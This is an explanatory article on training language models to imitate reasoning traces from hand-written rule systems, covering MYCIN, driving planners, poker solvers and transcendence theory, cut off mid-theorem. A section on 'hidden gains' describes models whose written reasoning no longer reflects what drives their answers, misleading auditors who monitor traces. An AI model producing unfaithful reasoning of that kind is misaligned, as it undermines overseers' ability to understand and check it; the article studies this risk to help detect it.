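# When a neural network learns its reasoning from a cruder rule system

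## Rule systems as teachers of written reasoning

A rule system is a program that uses hand-written rules, or heuristics, to map an input to a decision. Examples include motion planners for cars, medical expert systems and programs that sort documents by matching phrases. Because these programs work in explicit steps, engineers can write the steps out as text and train a neural network, usually a language model, to produce the same kind of text before it answers. The rule system is then the teacher and the network is the student. The teacher is often the cruder of the two, since a large network has knowledge from earlier training that the rules don't contain. The student may copy the teacher's mistakes or correct them, and it may do one in its answers and the other in its written reasons.

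### A small rule, and why anyone would train on it

The simplest teachers only attach labels. A heuristic labeller is a rule system that puts labels on training data in place of human annotators. Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, describe a widely used framework for building them, and give an example from biomedical papers. The program receives a sentence that mentions a chemical and a disease, and has to decide whether the sentence reports that the chemical causes the disease. One rule for the job runs as follows:

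- If the word "causes" stands between the two names and the chemical comes first, output True.
- If "causes" stands between them and the disease comes first, output False.
- Otherwise output nothing.

A labelling function is a map λ: X → Y ∪ {∅}, where X is the set of inputs, Y is the set of labels, and ∅ means that the function abstains.

A rule like this does not amount to an understanding of pharmacology, but it is cheaper than human labelling. Ratner and colleagues say deep networks need tens of thousands to millions of labelled examples. In medicine or intelligence work, only trained specialists can supply the labels, and a team that changes its definitions halfway through has to label everything again, whereas a revised rule can simply be rerun on the whole collection. In their user study, specialists who wrote rules built models 2.8 times faster, and with predictive performance 45.5%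 higher on average, than specialists who spent seven hours labelling by hand. Those models gave labels without written reasoning, so the result shows how efficiently rules can train a model, not how good the resulting reasoning would be. Rules are still used to label data. The CheXpert labeller uses them to extract findings from chest X-ray reports, and *Weak Supervision for Improved Precision in Search Systems* (2025) describes a system that labels hundreds of millions of data points.

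Unlike a bare label, a rule system can also provide a record of how it reached its decision, which programmers call an execution trace. For the sentence "Magnesium causes quadriplegia", the small rule's trace would show that the chemical is magnesium, the disease is quadriplegia, "causes" appears between them and the chemical comes first, so the output is True. Written out in sentences, this trace becomes a training target for the student's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer. Human annotators asked for reasons usually supply them after the fact, whereas the program's record lists the steps that produced the output. For this reason, *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a driving model on text drawn from the internal records of rule-based planners.

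### What the training rewards

The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing network further on pairs of inputs and target outputs so that it assigns the targets a higher probability. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that if the target is only a conclusion, the network learns to predict the answer without writing any steps. To train reasoning, engineers use targets that contain the full reasoning steps followed by the conclusion, commonly with special markers around the steps.

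Write x for the input, r for the trace and a for the answer, and break r and a into tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_\theta(a_k \mid x, r, a_{<k})$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, T for the number of trace tokens and K for the number of answer tokens. Each term is small when the network gives a high probability to the correct next token. Both sums adjust the same weights, so it is tempting to suppose that a network which has learned one has learned the other. The formula gives no such guarantee. In the second sum the answer depends on the input x as well as on the trace r. A network can therefore lower that sum by predicting the answer from the input directly, with little use of the trace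 it has just written. There is a further looseness: during training the answer always follows the teacher's own trace, while in use it follows whatever trace the student has produced.

The reasoning can also count far more than the answer in training, because developers commonly average the loss over all tokens and traces are long. *Balanced Thinking* (Perek, Wiesel and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset for image-and-text models in which the reasoning is on average about 150 times longer than the answer. If a trace has 150 tokens and the answer has one, giving the right answer a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the total loss, or less than 0.005 per token after averaging. Raising that probability to nearly one would lower the average loss by about as much as raising the probability of every trace token by half a percent. When Perek and colleagues averaged the two parts separately and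 gradually reduced the weight on the reasoning, accuracy on a science benchmark rose from 80.17% to 82.6% for one model but only from 85.77% to 85.92% for another. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports the same concern for safety classifiers, whose one-word verdict follows a long deliberation.

Several experiments show that the quality of a model's written reasoning and the accuracy of its answers can diverge, though none used quite the kind of teacher at issue here. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose target answers had no separate trace. Complete, non-empty traces quickly became rarer, but in several settings the models still did well when they wrote one, and accuracy on the final answers partly hid the loss. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*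 (2026) describes training a model to write filler text, such as counting from 1 to 100, that helps a different, strong model with arithmetic. The trained model learned to reproduce the filler but gained nothing from writing it, because the useful computation had never been in the text. Filler is an extreme case, since a rule system's trace does carry content. But even on mazes, where every training trace was a correct record of a search algorithm, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found networks that wrote invalid traces before correct answers.

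### Where rules fail

A blind spot is a class of inputs that a rule system consistently handles badly, as opposed to a stray error. Blind spots arise in three ways, and the small rule about chemicals and diseases has all three.

Rules may give the wrong answer. In "Quadriplegia has several causes, magnesium among them", the disease comes before the word "causes" and the chemical comes after it, so the rule outputs False, although the sentence states that magnesium causes quadriplegia. Rules may also give no answer. The rule abstains on "magnesium-induced quadriplegia" because the phrase does not contain the word "causes". Finally, rules may lack a variable that matters. The rule outputs True for "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia" because it cannot represent negation.

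A missing variable also produces wrong outputs, so the categories overlap, but it belongs in a separate category because it needs a different repair. An author can fix the first sentence by handling the rule's existing facts more carefully. Rearranging those facts won't handle the negation, and a trace written in the rule's vocabulary can't represent it.

Real systems fail in the same ways. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s, advised physicians on treating bacterial infections of the blood and meningitis. It was an expert system, a program intended to embody a specialist's knowledge of one field, and its builders drew its rules from experienced clinicians. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains their term for mapping such knowledge into a program, "knowledge engineering". *Some Expert System Need Common Sense* (1984), a lecture by the computer scientist John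 McCarthy on what expert systems lack, uses MYCIN as its main example. The bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease was understood only after MYCIN was finished, and when a physician entered the name of a new bacterium, the program returned only "unrecognized response", a failure the physician could at least notice.

For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline, an antibiotic, and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then because the diarrhoea also needs treatment. Every step in MYCIN's trace would still have been valid. According to McCarthy, its variables could range over bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness or death.

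### A good decision with a thin reason

A system with crude reasons can still make good decisions, as MYCIN did. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, seven Stanford physicians (five of them faculty specialists in infectious disease) and a medical student, and also included the treatment each patient had received. Eight outside specialists rated all the prescriptions without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program. MYCIN's prescriptions were rated acceptable 65% of the time, compared with an average of 55.5% for the faculty specialists. The best of the five specialists reached 62.5%, only two ratings out of eighty behind MYCIN. With only ten cases, these results suggest that MYCIN was about as good as the experts.

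William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN project, wanted to use its rules to teach medical students but found them inadequate. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) examines one of them: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule is sound for ordinary cases, but the program doesn't contain the reason for it. Tetracycline binds to calcium and settles in growing bones and teeth, which can permanently blacken a child's teeth. People regard that as a harm, so physicians avoid the drug. MYCIN's rule goes directly from the patient's age to the decision and omits the steps between, so when asked why it had withheld tetracycline, the program could only cite the rule.

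Clancey did not think the people who wrote the rule had been careless. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed in and followed, they very often could not, or did so slowly and tentatively. The intermediate steps are the same from one patient to the next, so an expert does not need to go through them each time. They matter in unusual cases. A physician who knows that the drug threatens the child's teeth but the infection threatens the child's life can break the rule on purpose.

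The rule has since developed another gap. It depends only on the patient's age and applies to the whole drug family, so it can't account for which drug is given or for how long. Doxycycline, a newer drug in the family, binds calcium less strongly, and Machuca-Portillo, Suárez-Marchena and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives*, note that the American Academy of Pediatrics concluded in 2018 that courses of up to 21 days are safe at any age. They pooled three comparative studies and found no significant increase in staining from the newer drugs, though the evidence is of low certainty.

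A MYCIN trace also contains steps that reflect how the program was built rather than medical reasoning. The program tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, and the rules were numbered in the order they were entered. Clancey points out that this was often the only reason the program asked one question before another. Some rules check that a patient is over 17 before asking about alcoholism. The age check spares the physician a pointless question, but in the trace it looks like evidence. A student network trained on such traces would learn these design details along with the medicine.

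Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey no longer regarded a rule's justification as an objective record of why the rule is correct. He wrote that any number of rationalisations for or against a rule are possible, depending on the circumstances of its use. This suggests a modest standard for judging a student network: its stated reasons improve on the rules when they name something relevant to the answer that the rules leave out. Whether those reasons in fact produced the answer is a separate question, and reasoning is called faithful when they did.

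### Four outcomes

Once training ends, the student's answers may be at the level of the rules or better, and so may its stated reasons.

| | Answers at the rules' level | Answers better than the rules' |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons at the rules' level | A copy: the student repeats the rules' errors, and its trace resembles the rules that produced them | A hidden gain: the student gets cases right that the rules get wrong, but still writes the rules' reasons |
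| Stated reasons better than the rules' | Decoration: the trace names considerations that the rules lack, and the answers do not improve | The hoped-for result: the student takes more into account and writes it down |

Training could lead to the hidden gain if a developer keeps the rules' traces but replaces the answers known to be wrong with gold labels, which are answers from a more reliable source such as an expert or a measured outcome. The second sum in the loss would then train the network to give better answers, while the first would still reward it for giving the old reasons.

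This cell should worry anyone who reads the traces to judge whether the model is safe to use.

A reader of the trace would misjudge what the model relies on. Suppose a six-year-old has Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a life-threatening infection for which doxycycline is now a first-line treatment. The model writes out the usual check on age and then recommends doxycycline. The answer is right, but the trace does not explain it. The model may have responded to the severity of the infection, or to something that happened to accompany doxycycline in the training records, such as the hospital that wrote the notes. Both would produce the same recommendation for this patient but could lead to different ones for the next. A good test score does not distinguish them if the test records come from the same hospitals.

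Decoration also misleads, because it makes the model look more careful than it is, but the model's answers are still those of a program whose faults an auditor can study. With a hidden gain, the rules are no longer a guide to the model's behaviour, although its traces suggest that they are.

A student's accuracy alone is not enough to determine which row of the table it belongs in. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026) describes a small model trained on written explanations of an expert chess system's computations. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 48.1%, but that figure measures only its answers. Because its training also included reinforcement learning, the figure doesn't show how accurate the model would have become through imitation alone.

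Three questions remain for any student of this kind. The first, inheritance, is how often the student repeats the rules' wrong answers in their blind spots and how often it corrects them. The second, the gap, is whether its stated reasons improve when its answers do. The third, detection, is how an overseer with access only to the model's outputs, or perhaps also its weights, could tell a hidden gain, where only the answers improve, from the hoped-for result, where the stated reasons improve too. Detection is easier with a rule system than with most teachers in one respect, because the rule system still exists as a program. An auditor can run it on the facts that the student states and see whether the student's answer follows.

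## Turning a rule system's decisions into reasoning traces

A rule system produces decisions and, at best, a log. Before a student network can learn to reason from it, someone has to produce readable text for every training example. Engineers can write out the system's execution, fill sentence templates with data the system used, search for explanations that help a network predict the system's decision, or ask a language model to explain the decision afterwards. The last two methods need no access to the system's internals, so they are easy to apply but may produce text that doesn't describe how the system reached its decision.

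Much of the detailed work concerns driving. A planner is the program that works out where a car should go over the next few seconds. Engineers can run the planner thousands of times in a simulator and record everything it computes.

### Writing out the execution

Gao and colleagues worked with three planners. The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is a formula for following the vehicle ahead. IDM-MOBIL adds rules for changing lanes. PDM-Closed generates several candidate trajectories, rejects those that fail safety checks, scores the rest and selects the best. None of the three copes with every situation, so the researchers sorted their scenes into 59 types and assigned each type to the planner that had driven it best in simulation. They then built the training data in four steps:

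1. Run the assigned planner and log its internal state without altering the computation. The log holds the route, the relevant vehicles, the active safety constraints, the result for each candidate trajectory, the scores and the final selection.
2. Discard the run if the car collided, left the road or failed to complete its planned trajectory.
3. Convert the log into text with four slots: the scene, the constraint in force, the candidates (or how the gap to an obstacle develops) and the decision.
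4. Place this text before the planner's trajectory, and fine-tune the student to produce both.

The corpus contains 77,558 examples from 520 scenarios, split so that no scenario appears in both training and testing. The student is Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights that accepts images as well as text. It receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and outputs the car's positions over the next five seconds.

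Write P for the planner, S for the conversion into text and e for the execution trace. Then

$$(a, e) = P(x), \qquad r = S(e)$$

where x, r and a are the input, the reasoning trace and the answer, as before. The answer and the execution trace come from the same run, so the text describes a computation that really did produce the decision. Anything missing from P is also missing from r. The conversion S can add losses and distortions of its own, and one of the published examples shows how.

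In that example a car moving at 4.3 metres per second approaches a red light. The researchers wrote two versions of each trace. In the first line of the concise one, the light is 11.6 m away, the planner needs a gap of 12.9 m, and the car therefore brakes gently, with an acceleration of −0.28 m/s². Nine similar lines follow, one for each half-second. The standard IDM formula reproduces the numbers:

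$$\dot v = \alpha\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{\alpha\beta}}$$

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the obstacle and Δv the speed at which the gap is closing. The desired gap, s*, depends on a minimum distance s₀, a time headway T, an acceleration α and a comfortable braking rate β. With s₀ = 1 m, T = 1.5 s, α = 1 m/s² and β = 3 m/s², the desired gap is 12.9 m and the acceleration is −0.28 m/s², as in the trace.

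The detailed version puts the same numbers into full sentences and wrongly describes the 12.9 m as the "safe stopping distance". A car braking at 3 m/s² from this speed stops in about 3.1 m. Half of the 12.9 m is headway, the distance a driver keeps behind a moving vehicle, which is included because the formula treats a red light as a stationary car. The error comes from the sentence template, as the planner doesn't calculate a stopping distance. By the tenth step, the detailed text describes a gap of 1.1 m as "less than" a required 1.1 m, then gives an instruction to brake and adds that the car has already stopped. These errors are small, but the student learns to write them too.

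The researchers deliberately removed loop counters, temporary values and the planners' own variable names, because a student that imitated them would memorise the workings of one program. This deals with part of the problem that Clancey found in MYCIN, whose traces mixed medical steps with the order in which someone had entered the rules. But the researchers also removed the planners' names. Different planners can choose different trajectories in the same scene, so the outcome depends partly on which planner was assigned to that type of scene, and this information is missing from every trace.

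The teacher and the student also receive different inputs. The red-light trace begins with a count of 37 objects within detection range and gives distances to the nearest ten centimetres. The planner had these figures as numbers, but the student has to estimate them from images, in one version from three cameras that don't cover the rear of the car. Training therefore rewards the student for writing exact figures about things it may be unable to see.

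Gao and colleagues tested whether the traces helped by training versions of the student on identical trajectories with no reasoning, concise reasoning or detailed reasoning. The error below is the average distance between predicted and target positions over three seconds. The miss rate is the share of predictions whose error exceeded a set threshold.

| Text before the trajectory | Error, three cameras | Miss rate, three cameras | Error, eight cameras | Miss rate, eight cameras |
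|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Concise | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The concise text accounts for most of the gain, although in the published examples the detailed text lengthens the student's output by a further factor of two to three. The red-light example suggests why. In the detailed trace, the car is moving at 3.8 m/s after the second step, and the target trajectory advances it by 1.91 m during the third, which is 3.8 × 0.5 apart from rounding. The other steps match in the same way. By writing the trace, the student does most of the arithmetic needed to predict the planner's trajectory, and the concise version already contains the accelerations needed to calculate the speeds.

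The experiment measures how closely the student copies the rules. The target is always the planner's own trajectory, so if a planner brakes late for a cyclist and the student brakes earlier, the student's error goes up. In *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey of reasoning in driving models, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general point that displacement measures can penalise safe behaviour that differs from the recorded trajectory. The filter in step 2 also keeps the planners' crashes out of the data, which leaves few of their worst mistakes for a student to correct. The researchers compared the student's predictions with stored trajectories and never had it drive. The table is good evidence that logged traces help a network learn what the rules do, but it could not have shown a student surpassing them. Gao and colleagues themselves say that the model inherits the limits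 of its teachers.

### Filling sentence templates

A full log is often longer than anyone wants to read. In *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a driving model on short comments about what the car should do next and why. Their teacher was PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver for the CARLA simulator. According to Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *PlanRL*, PDM-Lite identifies the type of scenario and applies rules written for it, with settings that people have to tune by hand. Rule-based drivers usually output only actions, and Lim and colleagues object that this gives a student little intermediate information to learn from. Engineers can save more than the usual output, however. Renz and colleagues stored part of the simulator's state, along with the object that PDM-Lite's car-following rule was responding to.

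Their software assembles each comment from parts. The first sentence describes the route, and by default it is "Follow the route." If the car has to leave its lane, a sentence for that scenario replaces the default, such as "Overtake the bikes on your lane." Next comes one of six speed phrases, among them "Slow down" and "Remain stopped", and then a reason built around the stored object. A typical comment has this form:

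> Follow the route. Slow down to avoid a collision with the [colour] [type of vehicle] [position].

With the blanks filled, the last part might read "the blue SUV to the front right". Near a junction, the software adds a note about other vehicles there.

This template has room for only one object, so if a cyclist beside the SUV also matters, the comment leaves the cyclist out. The comment contains no distances or speeds, so a reader can't use it to recalculate how hard the car should brake, which the planner log does allow. It also leaves out any manoeuvres the planner considered and rejected. The default route sentence covers every scene in which the car needs no detour, whatever else is going on. The researchers' validation set contains 190 types of comment, which is a small number to cover all the reasons a driver might have.

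The software also guesses some comments from what the car does next. If the car is stopped in front of an obstacle it needs to pass and stays there for the next two seconds, the software writes "Wait for a gap in the traffic before changing lanes." A car that stayed there for some other reason would get the same comment, and the student would learn a false explanation of a correct action.

Renz and colleagues limited the text in the templates to what the student could observe, a limit the planner logs don't have. When the car returns to its lane after passing an accident or construction site, the comment refers only to "the obstacle", because the student has a front camera and the site has usually gone out of view.

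The student learned to write the comments well. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated their similarity to the reference text at 78.94, against 14.95 for the student's base model before training. The student's driving score was 85.07 with a comment before each action and 84.41 without one, a gap smaller than the variation between training runs. Renz and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit and suspect that the method needs data made specifically for it.

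Planner logs helped and template comments didn't, which may be because the logs contain numbers. A student can derive a trajectory from a list of accelerations, but with only "slow down" it has to do nearly all of the calculation from the image. The comparison supports this explanation but doesn't establish it, because one experiment measured resemblance to a planner and the other measured success at driving a simulated route.

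DriveCoT, a dataset from 2024, also uses CARLA. *Reasoning to Regulate* (2026) describes it as pairing driving scenes with written rationales, and as including a baseline model that predicts both the rationale and the controls. The labels come from a rule-based driver, and the reasoning follows a checklist. *Chain-of-Thought for Autonomous Driving* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, 2025) says the checklist covers possible collisions, traffic signs, the vehicle ahead and the road. Omissions are easy to spot because every trace should contain the same items. But Tang and colleagues warn that fixed templates can lead to too much reasoning in simple scenes and too little detail when several road users are negotiating for space. A hazard that isn't on the checklist can also affect the student's action without the template having anywhere to mention it.

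### Reconstructing reasons from actions

For some programs, a log would be useless as an explanation. A poker solver, for example, finds its strategy by simulating the game repeatedly and adjusting its probabilities after each pass. For a given hand, its strategy might be to fold 60% of the time and call the other 40%. A huge number of small updates produced these probabilities, and none of them resembles a reason to fold or call.

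Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LeAct*, reconstruct reasons for experts of this kind. They give the student, an eight-billion-weight model called Qwen3-8B, the state of the game and a rough description of the expert's strategy, such as "Fold often; call sometimes; raise never." The student then writes eight candidate explanations of why that strategy is right. Each candidate r gets a score:

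$$\Delta(r; x, a) = \log p_\theta(a \mid x, r) - \log p_\theta(a \mid x)$$

The first term is the log-probability the student gives the expert's action a after reading the explanation. The second is its log-probability without that explanation, which the researchers estimate from four traces the student writes without seeing the expert's action. If an explanation raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.6, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. When the expert supplies a set of probabilities, the score averages over them. The researchers keep at most two explanations per state, and only those with positive scores. They train the student to write these explanations followed by the expert's exact probabilities, then repeat the process with the improved student for up to three rounds.

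The researchers compared the method with two others. In direct imitation, the student learns the expert's probabilities without writing any reasoning. In expert iteration, the student reasons without having seen the answer, and the researchers keep the attempts whose answers come closest to the expert's. The next table gives exploitability, which measures how much an ideal opponent could win against the student. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Leduc Hold'em is a simplified form of poker in which the number of situations depends on the size of the deck.

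| Game | Situations | Direct imitation | Expert iteration | Explanations selected by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc Hold'em, small | 4,032 | 0.003 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Leduc Hold'em, medium | 47,040 | 0.024 | 0.319 | 0.037 |
| Leduc Hold'em, large | 79,872 | 0.498 | 0.501 | 0.092 |
| Liar's Dice | 24,576 | 0.018 | 0.156 | 0.002 |

In the small and medium versions of Leduc, the student did best when it learned the answers without reasons, presumably because it could memorise most of them. Explanations began to help in the large version. They also helped in Flop Hold'em, which has around a billion situations, most of them absent from training. The student with selected explanations beat the other two there by about 60 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand.

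Two results suggest that the score picks out useful explanations. When Yang and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random choice in the medium version of Leduc, the student became easier to exploit. In Liar's Dice, exploitability was 0.439 without the scoring stage, compared with 0.002 after two rounds with it. Before the first round, the researchers trained the student on explanations written by large commercial models, including Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, so its way of writing about poker came partly from those models.

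An explanation can be useful without being the expert's reason. In one example, the student holds a seven, the shared card is a three, and the opponent has bet after a check. According to the explanation that survived selection, the student has no pair, the bet suggests a stronger hand, and raising would drive out weak hands while strong ones stayed in. This is sensible poker, but it describes the game rather than the computation of the solver, which has no representation of what a bet suggests.

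It also ends by recommending mostly folding, some calling and very little raising, which restates the hint from the prompt. Such explanations can raise the probability of the expert's action by giving the answer away. Yang and colleagues report that bare restatements of the hint score close to zero or below, and that explanations quoting the solver's exact probabilities scored lower on average than those that didn't. The problem did appear in a variant that trained the student on its own action probabilities instead of the solver's. In that variant, 93.6% of the explanations repeated the solver's numbers, which the student had largely learned by then, and exploitability rose to 1.06, compared with 0.16 for the usual method at the same stage.

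The experts in these games are close to optimal. This matters for anyone who wants to use the method with crude rules, because the score measures how much an argument raises the probability of the expert's action, whether or not that action is right. When the expert is wrong, the procedure selects the most persuasive argument for the mistake. For example, the small rule wrongly labels the sentence "Quadriplegia has several causes, magnesium among them" False. Suppose the student gives that label a probability of 1%, and a specious argument raises it to 5%. The score is log 5, about 1.6, so the argument passes easily.

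One of the experiments did use imperfect teachers. In a simulated robotics task, the student learned to stack cubes from the recorded actions of three large language models, with a simpler measure of agreement in place of the score. On 20 tasks that none of the teachers had fully solved, it put an average of 58% of the cubes in the right place, compared with 49% for the teachers. This suggests that a student can outperform its teachers, but the researchers trained it only on the teachers' successful runs, so it never had to explain an error.

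### Asking a language model to explain the decision

The easiest method is to give a language model the input and the decision and ask for the reasoning that connects them. This works for any program, even one whose code can't be inspected, and the text is usually easier to read than a log. But the language model has no information about how the program reached its decision unless someone provides it.

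When a rule system's decision is right, a language model's explanation of it may be better than the system's own. To explain MYCIN's refusal to prescribe tetracycline to a six-year-old, a current language model would probably mention calcium and permanent staining of the teeth. This is medically correct, but it misdescribes MYCIN, which checked only the patient's age. A student trained on such text could learn to give better reasons without giving better answers.

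Wrong decisions are more troublesome. To justify "False" for the magnesium sentence, a model might write that the sentence only lists magnesium as a possible factor and doesn't assert that it causes the disease. This reads like careful analysis, but the sentence does assert that. A student trained on the program's log would instead learn that the answer is False because the disease comes before the word "causes". That reason is plainly crude, and because it always takes the same form, an auditor can search the data for every example that relies on it. Invented justifications vary between examples, and nothing in them shows that they all come from one bad rule. They may also damage the student's reasoning more widely, by training it to draw conclusions that the stated facts don't support.

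Researchers who use the other methods cite this risk as a reason for their choice. Gao and colleagues argue that reasoning and action are only loosely connected in driving models because people or other models write the explanations after the fact. Yang and colleagues object that such an explanation can be plausible without having any causal link to the action. Tang and colleagues consider this rationalisation the core risk of descriptive reasoning in driving, because text can look like reasoning when a separate component produced the action.

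Checks can reduce the risk. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a driving model trained on explanations produced by automatic labelling with human involvement, each tied to a driving decision. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, then encourages the model's reasoning to agree with its actions. This should remove explanations that contradict what the car did. It is less effective against untrue explanations that fit the action, because a false explanation and the real cause can predict the same manoeuvre.

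It is safer to use a language model to vary the wording of text whose content comes from the program. Renz and colleagues took questions and answers about driving scenes that software had generated from templates, and had GPT-4 write 20 alternative phrasings of each sentence so that the student would not overfit to particular phrases. The facts still came from the simulator. Someone should compare the new wording with the original, since rewording alone produced the false "stopping distance" in the red-light trace.

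### Choosing a method

Engineers should write out the execution if they can log the rules' steps and somebody will read the traces to find out why the system acts as it does. It is the only one of the four methods that starts from the steps that produced the decision. The numbers are worth keeping too, even if they make the traces harder to read, because they let an auditor recompute the answer from the stated facts. Templates are a reasonable substitute when the log is too long or refers to things the student can't observe, as long as each sentence comes from a variable the program used. A sentence inferred from what the car did next counts as an after-the-fact explanation.

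If the rule system's steps can't be logged, or would mean nothing as text, no method will recover the true cause of its decisions. The aim then has to change, usually to accuracy, and for accuracy there is better evidence for Yang and colleagues' selected explanations than for unfiltered narration. That evidence comes from experts that were nearly always right. With a cruder teacher, it would be prudent to check its decisions against gold labels and drop the wrong ones before a model explains them.

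Some readers also don't need the program's reason. A medical student learns more from the explanation about calcium and teeth than from a rule about age. Engineers who prefer narrated text for such readers can still store the execution log beside each example. The log takes up little space and lets anyone check later how far the explanation departs from the rule.

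## When a student corrects the rules' errors and when it copies them

Whichever method engineers use to write the traces, the training data will contain some of the rule system's mistakes. Whether the student repeats them depends partly on whether they are random or consistent. A rule system that errs at random will usually answer similar questions correctly, so its data still favor the right answer overall, whereas one with a blind spot gives the same wrong answer every time.

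### Random and systematic errors

Suppose that each time a teacher answers a four-option question, it has a 60% chance of giving the right answer and a 40% chance of picking one of the four at random. A random pick is right a quarter of the time, so the teacher is right 70% of the time and gives each wrong option 10% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies perfectly and answers in the same proportions will also be right 70% of the time, but if it always gives the most likely answer, it will be right every time.

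Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a general version of this. Their noisy expert picks at random from the set of options 𝒴 with probability ρ and otherwise answers like an ideal expert f*:

$$f_\rho(y\mid x)=\frac{\rho}{|\mathcal Y|}+(1-\rho)\,f^*(y\mid x)$$

The random part adds the same amount to every option's probability, so the best option remains the most likely however noisy the expert is, provided ρ is less than 1. A user can exploit this by lowering the model's temperature, which controls how strongly it favours likely outputs. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from the probabilities it has learned, and near zero it almost always gives the most likely answer. According to the proposition, a student that has learned the noisy expert's probabilities will outperform the expert at any sufficiently low temperature. If the temperature isn't lowered, a student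 that fits its data perfectly can't outperform the best of its teachers, at least when they all label the same inputs equally often, because its output is the average of theirs.

Zhang and colleagues ran a practical test in chess, training models on games by human players below a maximum rating. The models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a sampling temperature of 0.001. A model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its limit, which they connect with a lack of diversity in its data.

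A deterministic program that is right on 70% of inputs has the same accuracy as the noisy teacher, but on the inputs it gets wrong, the most likely label in the training data is the wrong one. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't help, and a student that fits the data perfectly will stay at 70%. For example, the small rule about chemicals and diseases will label "Quadriplegia has several causes, magnesium among them" False every time it runs.

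Several rules together offer more hope, because they can disagree. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways in which a student can outperform all of its teachers:

- **Skill denoising.** The teachers label the same kinds of input and make independent errors, so the most common answer is usually right.
- **Skill selection.** Each teacher labels more of the inputs it is good at, so good labels outnumber bad ones.
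- **Skill generalization.** The student answers questions that no teacher could, by combining facts from different teachers.

Denoising can work even with very poor teachers. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of a set of invented facts. At a temperature of zero, the model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly, while at a temperature of 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. But the simulation generated each expert's errors independently. Ten rules written by the same person are unlikely to err independently. If none of them can represent negation, every rule that fires on "No study has found that magnesium causes quadriplegia" may give the same wrong answer.

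Skill selection is a better description of well-written rules, which abstain outside their field. For two teachers a and b, it requires

$$\mathbb E\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big]>0$$

where r is a teacher's expected score on an input and g is its share of the labels for that input. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of sentence. Rule a is right on 90% of one kind and 50% of the other, and rule b is the reverse, so each is right 70% of the time overall. If each rule supplies 80% of the labels for the kind it handles well, the expression equals 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and a student that matches the mixture is right 82% of the time. If the rules share the labels equally, the expression is zero and the student gets 70%, no better than either rule.

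### How a student can correct a deterministic rule

Much of this theory assumes a student that can fit the labels for each input separately. Real networks treat similar inputs similarly, so they can correct even a rule that never varies. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) worked out when this happens in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They call a label from a rule or a weaker model a pseudolabel. Pseudolabel correction means the student is more accurate than the rules on inputs the rules label. Coverage expansion means the student also does well on inputs where the rules abstain.

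Their example is a program that sorts film reviews by counting two words. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible" and negative if "horrible" appears more often, and it abstains if the counts are equal. So if a reviewer complains that watching the film was "an incredible burden", the program labels the review positive.

A paraphrase might call the film "a horrible burden", and the program would label that correctly. A student that treats the two sentences as equivalent will tend to give them the same label, so one of its labels has to differ from the program's. If similar complaints mostly have the right label, the student will usually fit the data best by departing from the program's label on the mislabelled sentence.

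Lang and colleagues define the neighbourhood of a text as the set of its paraphrases, although the mathematics works for other kinds of similarity. Within one true class, such as negative reviews, let G be the reviews the program labels correctly and B the ones it mislabels. For a set U of reviews in G, let N(U) be all their neighbours. The data have expansion c if, for every sufficiently large U that the student could get right while treating neighbours alike,

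$$P(N(U)\mid B) > c\,P(U\mid G)$$

Correctly labelled reviews must have many mislabelled neighbours. If c is 0.85 and the student gets 90% of G right, then at least 76% of B lies next to a review the student gets right. A student that gives neighbours the same answer will get those reviews in B right too.

Their Theorem 4.1 turns this into a limit on the student's error. Write α for the program's error rate within the class, d for how often the student disagrees with the program, and n for the share of reviews on which the student gives some neighbour a different answer. Then

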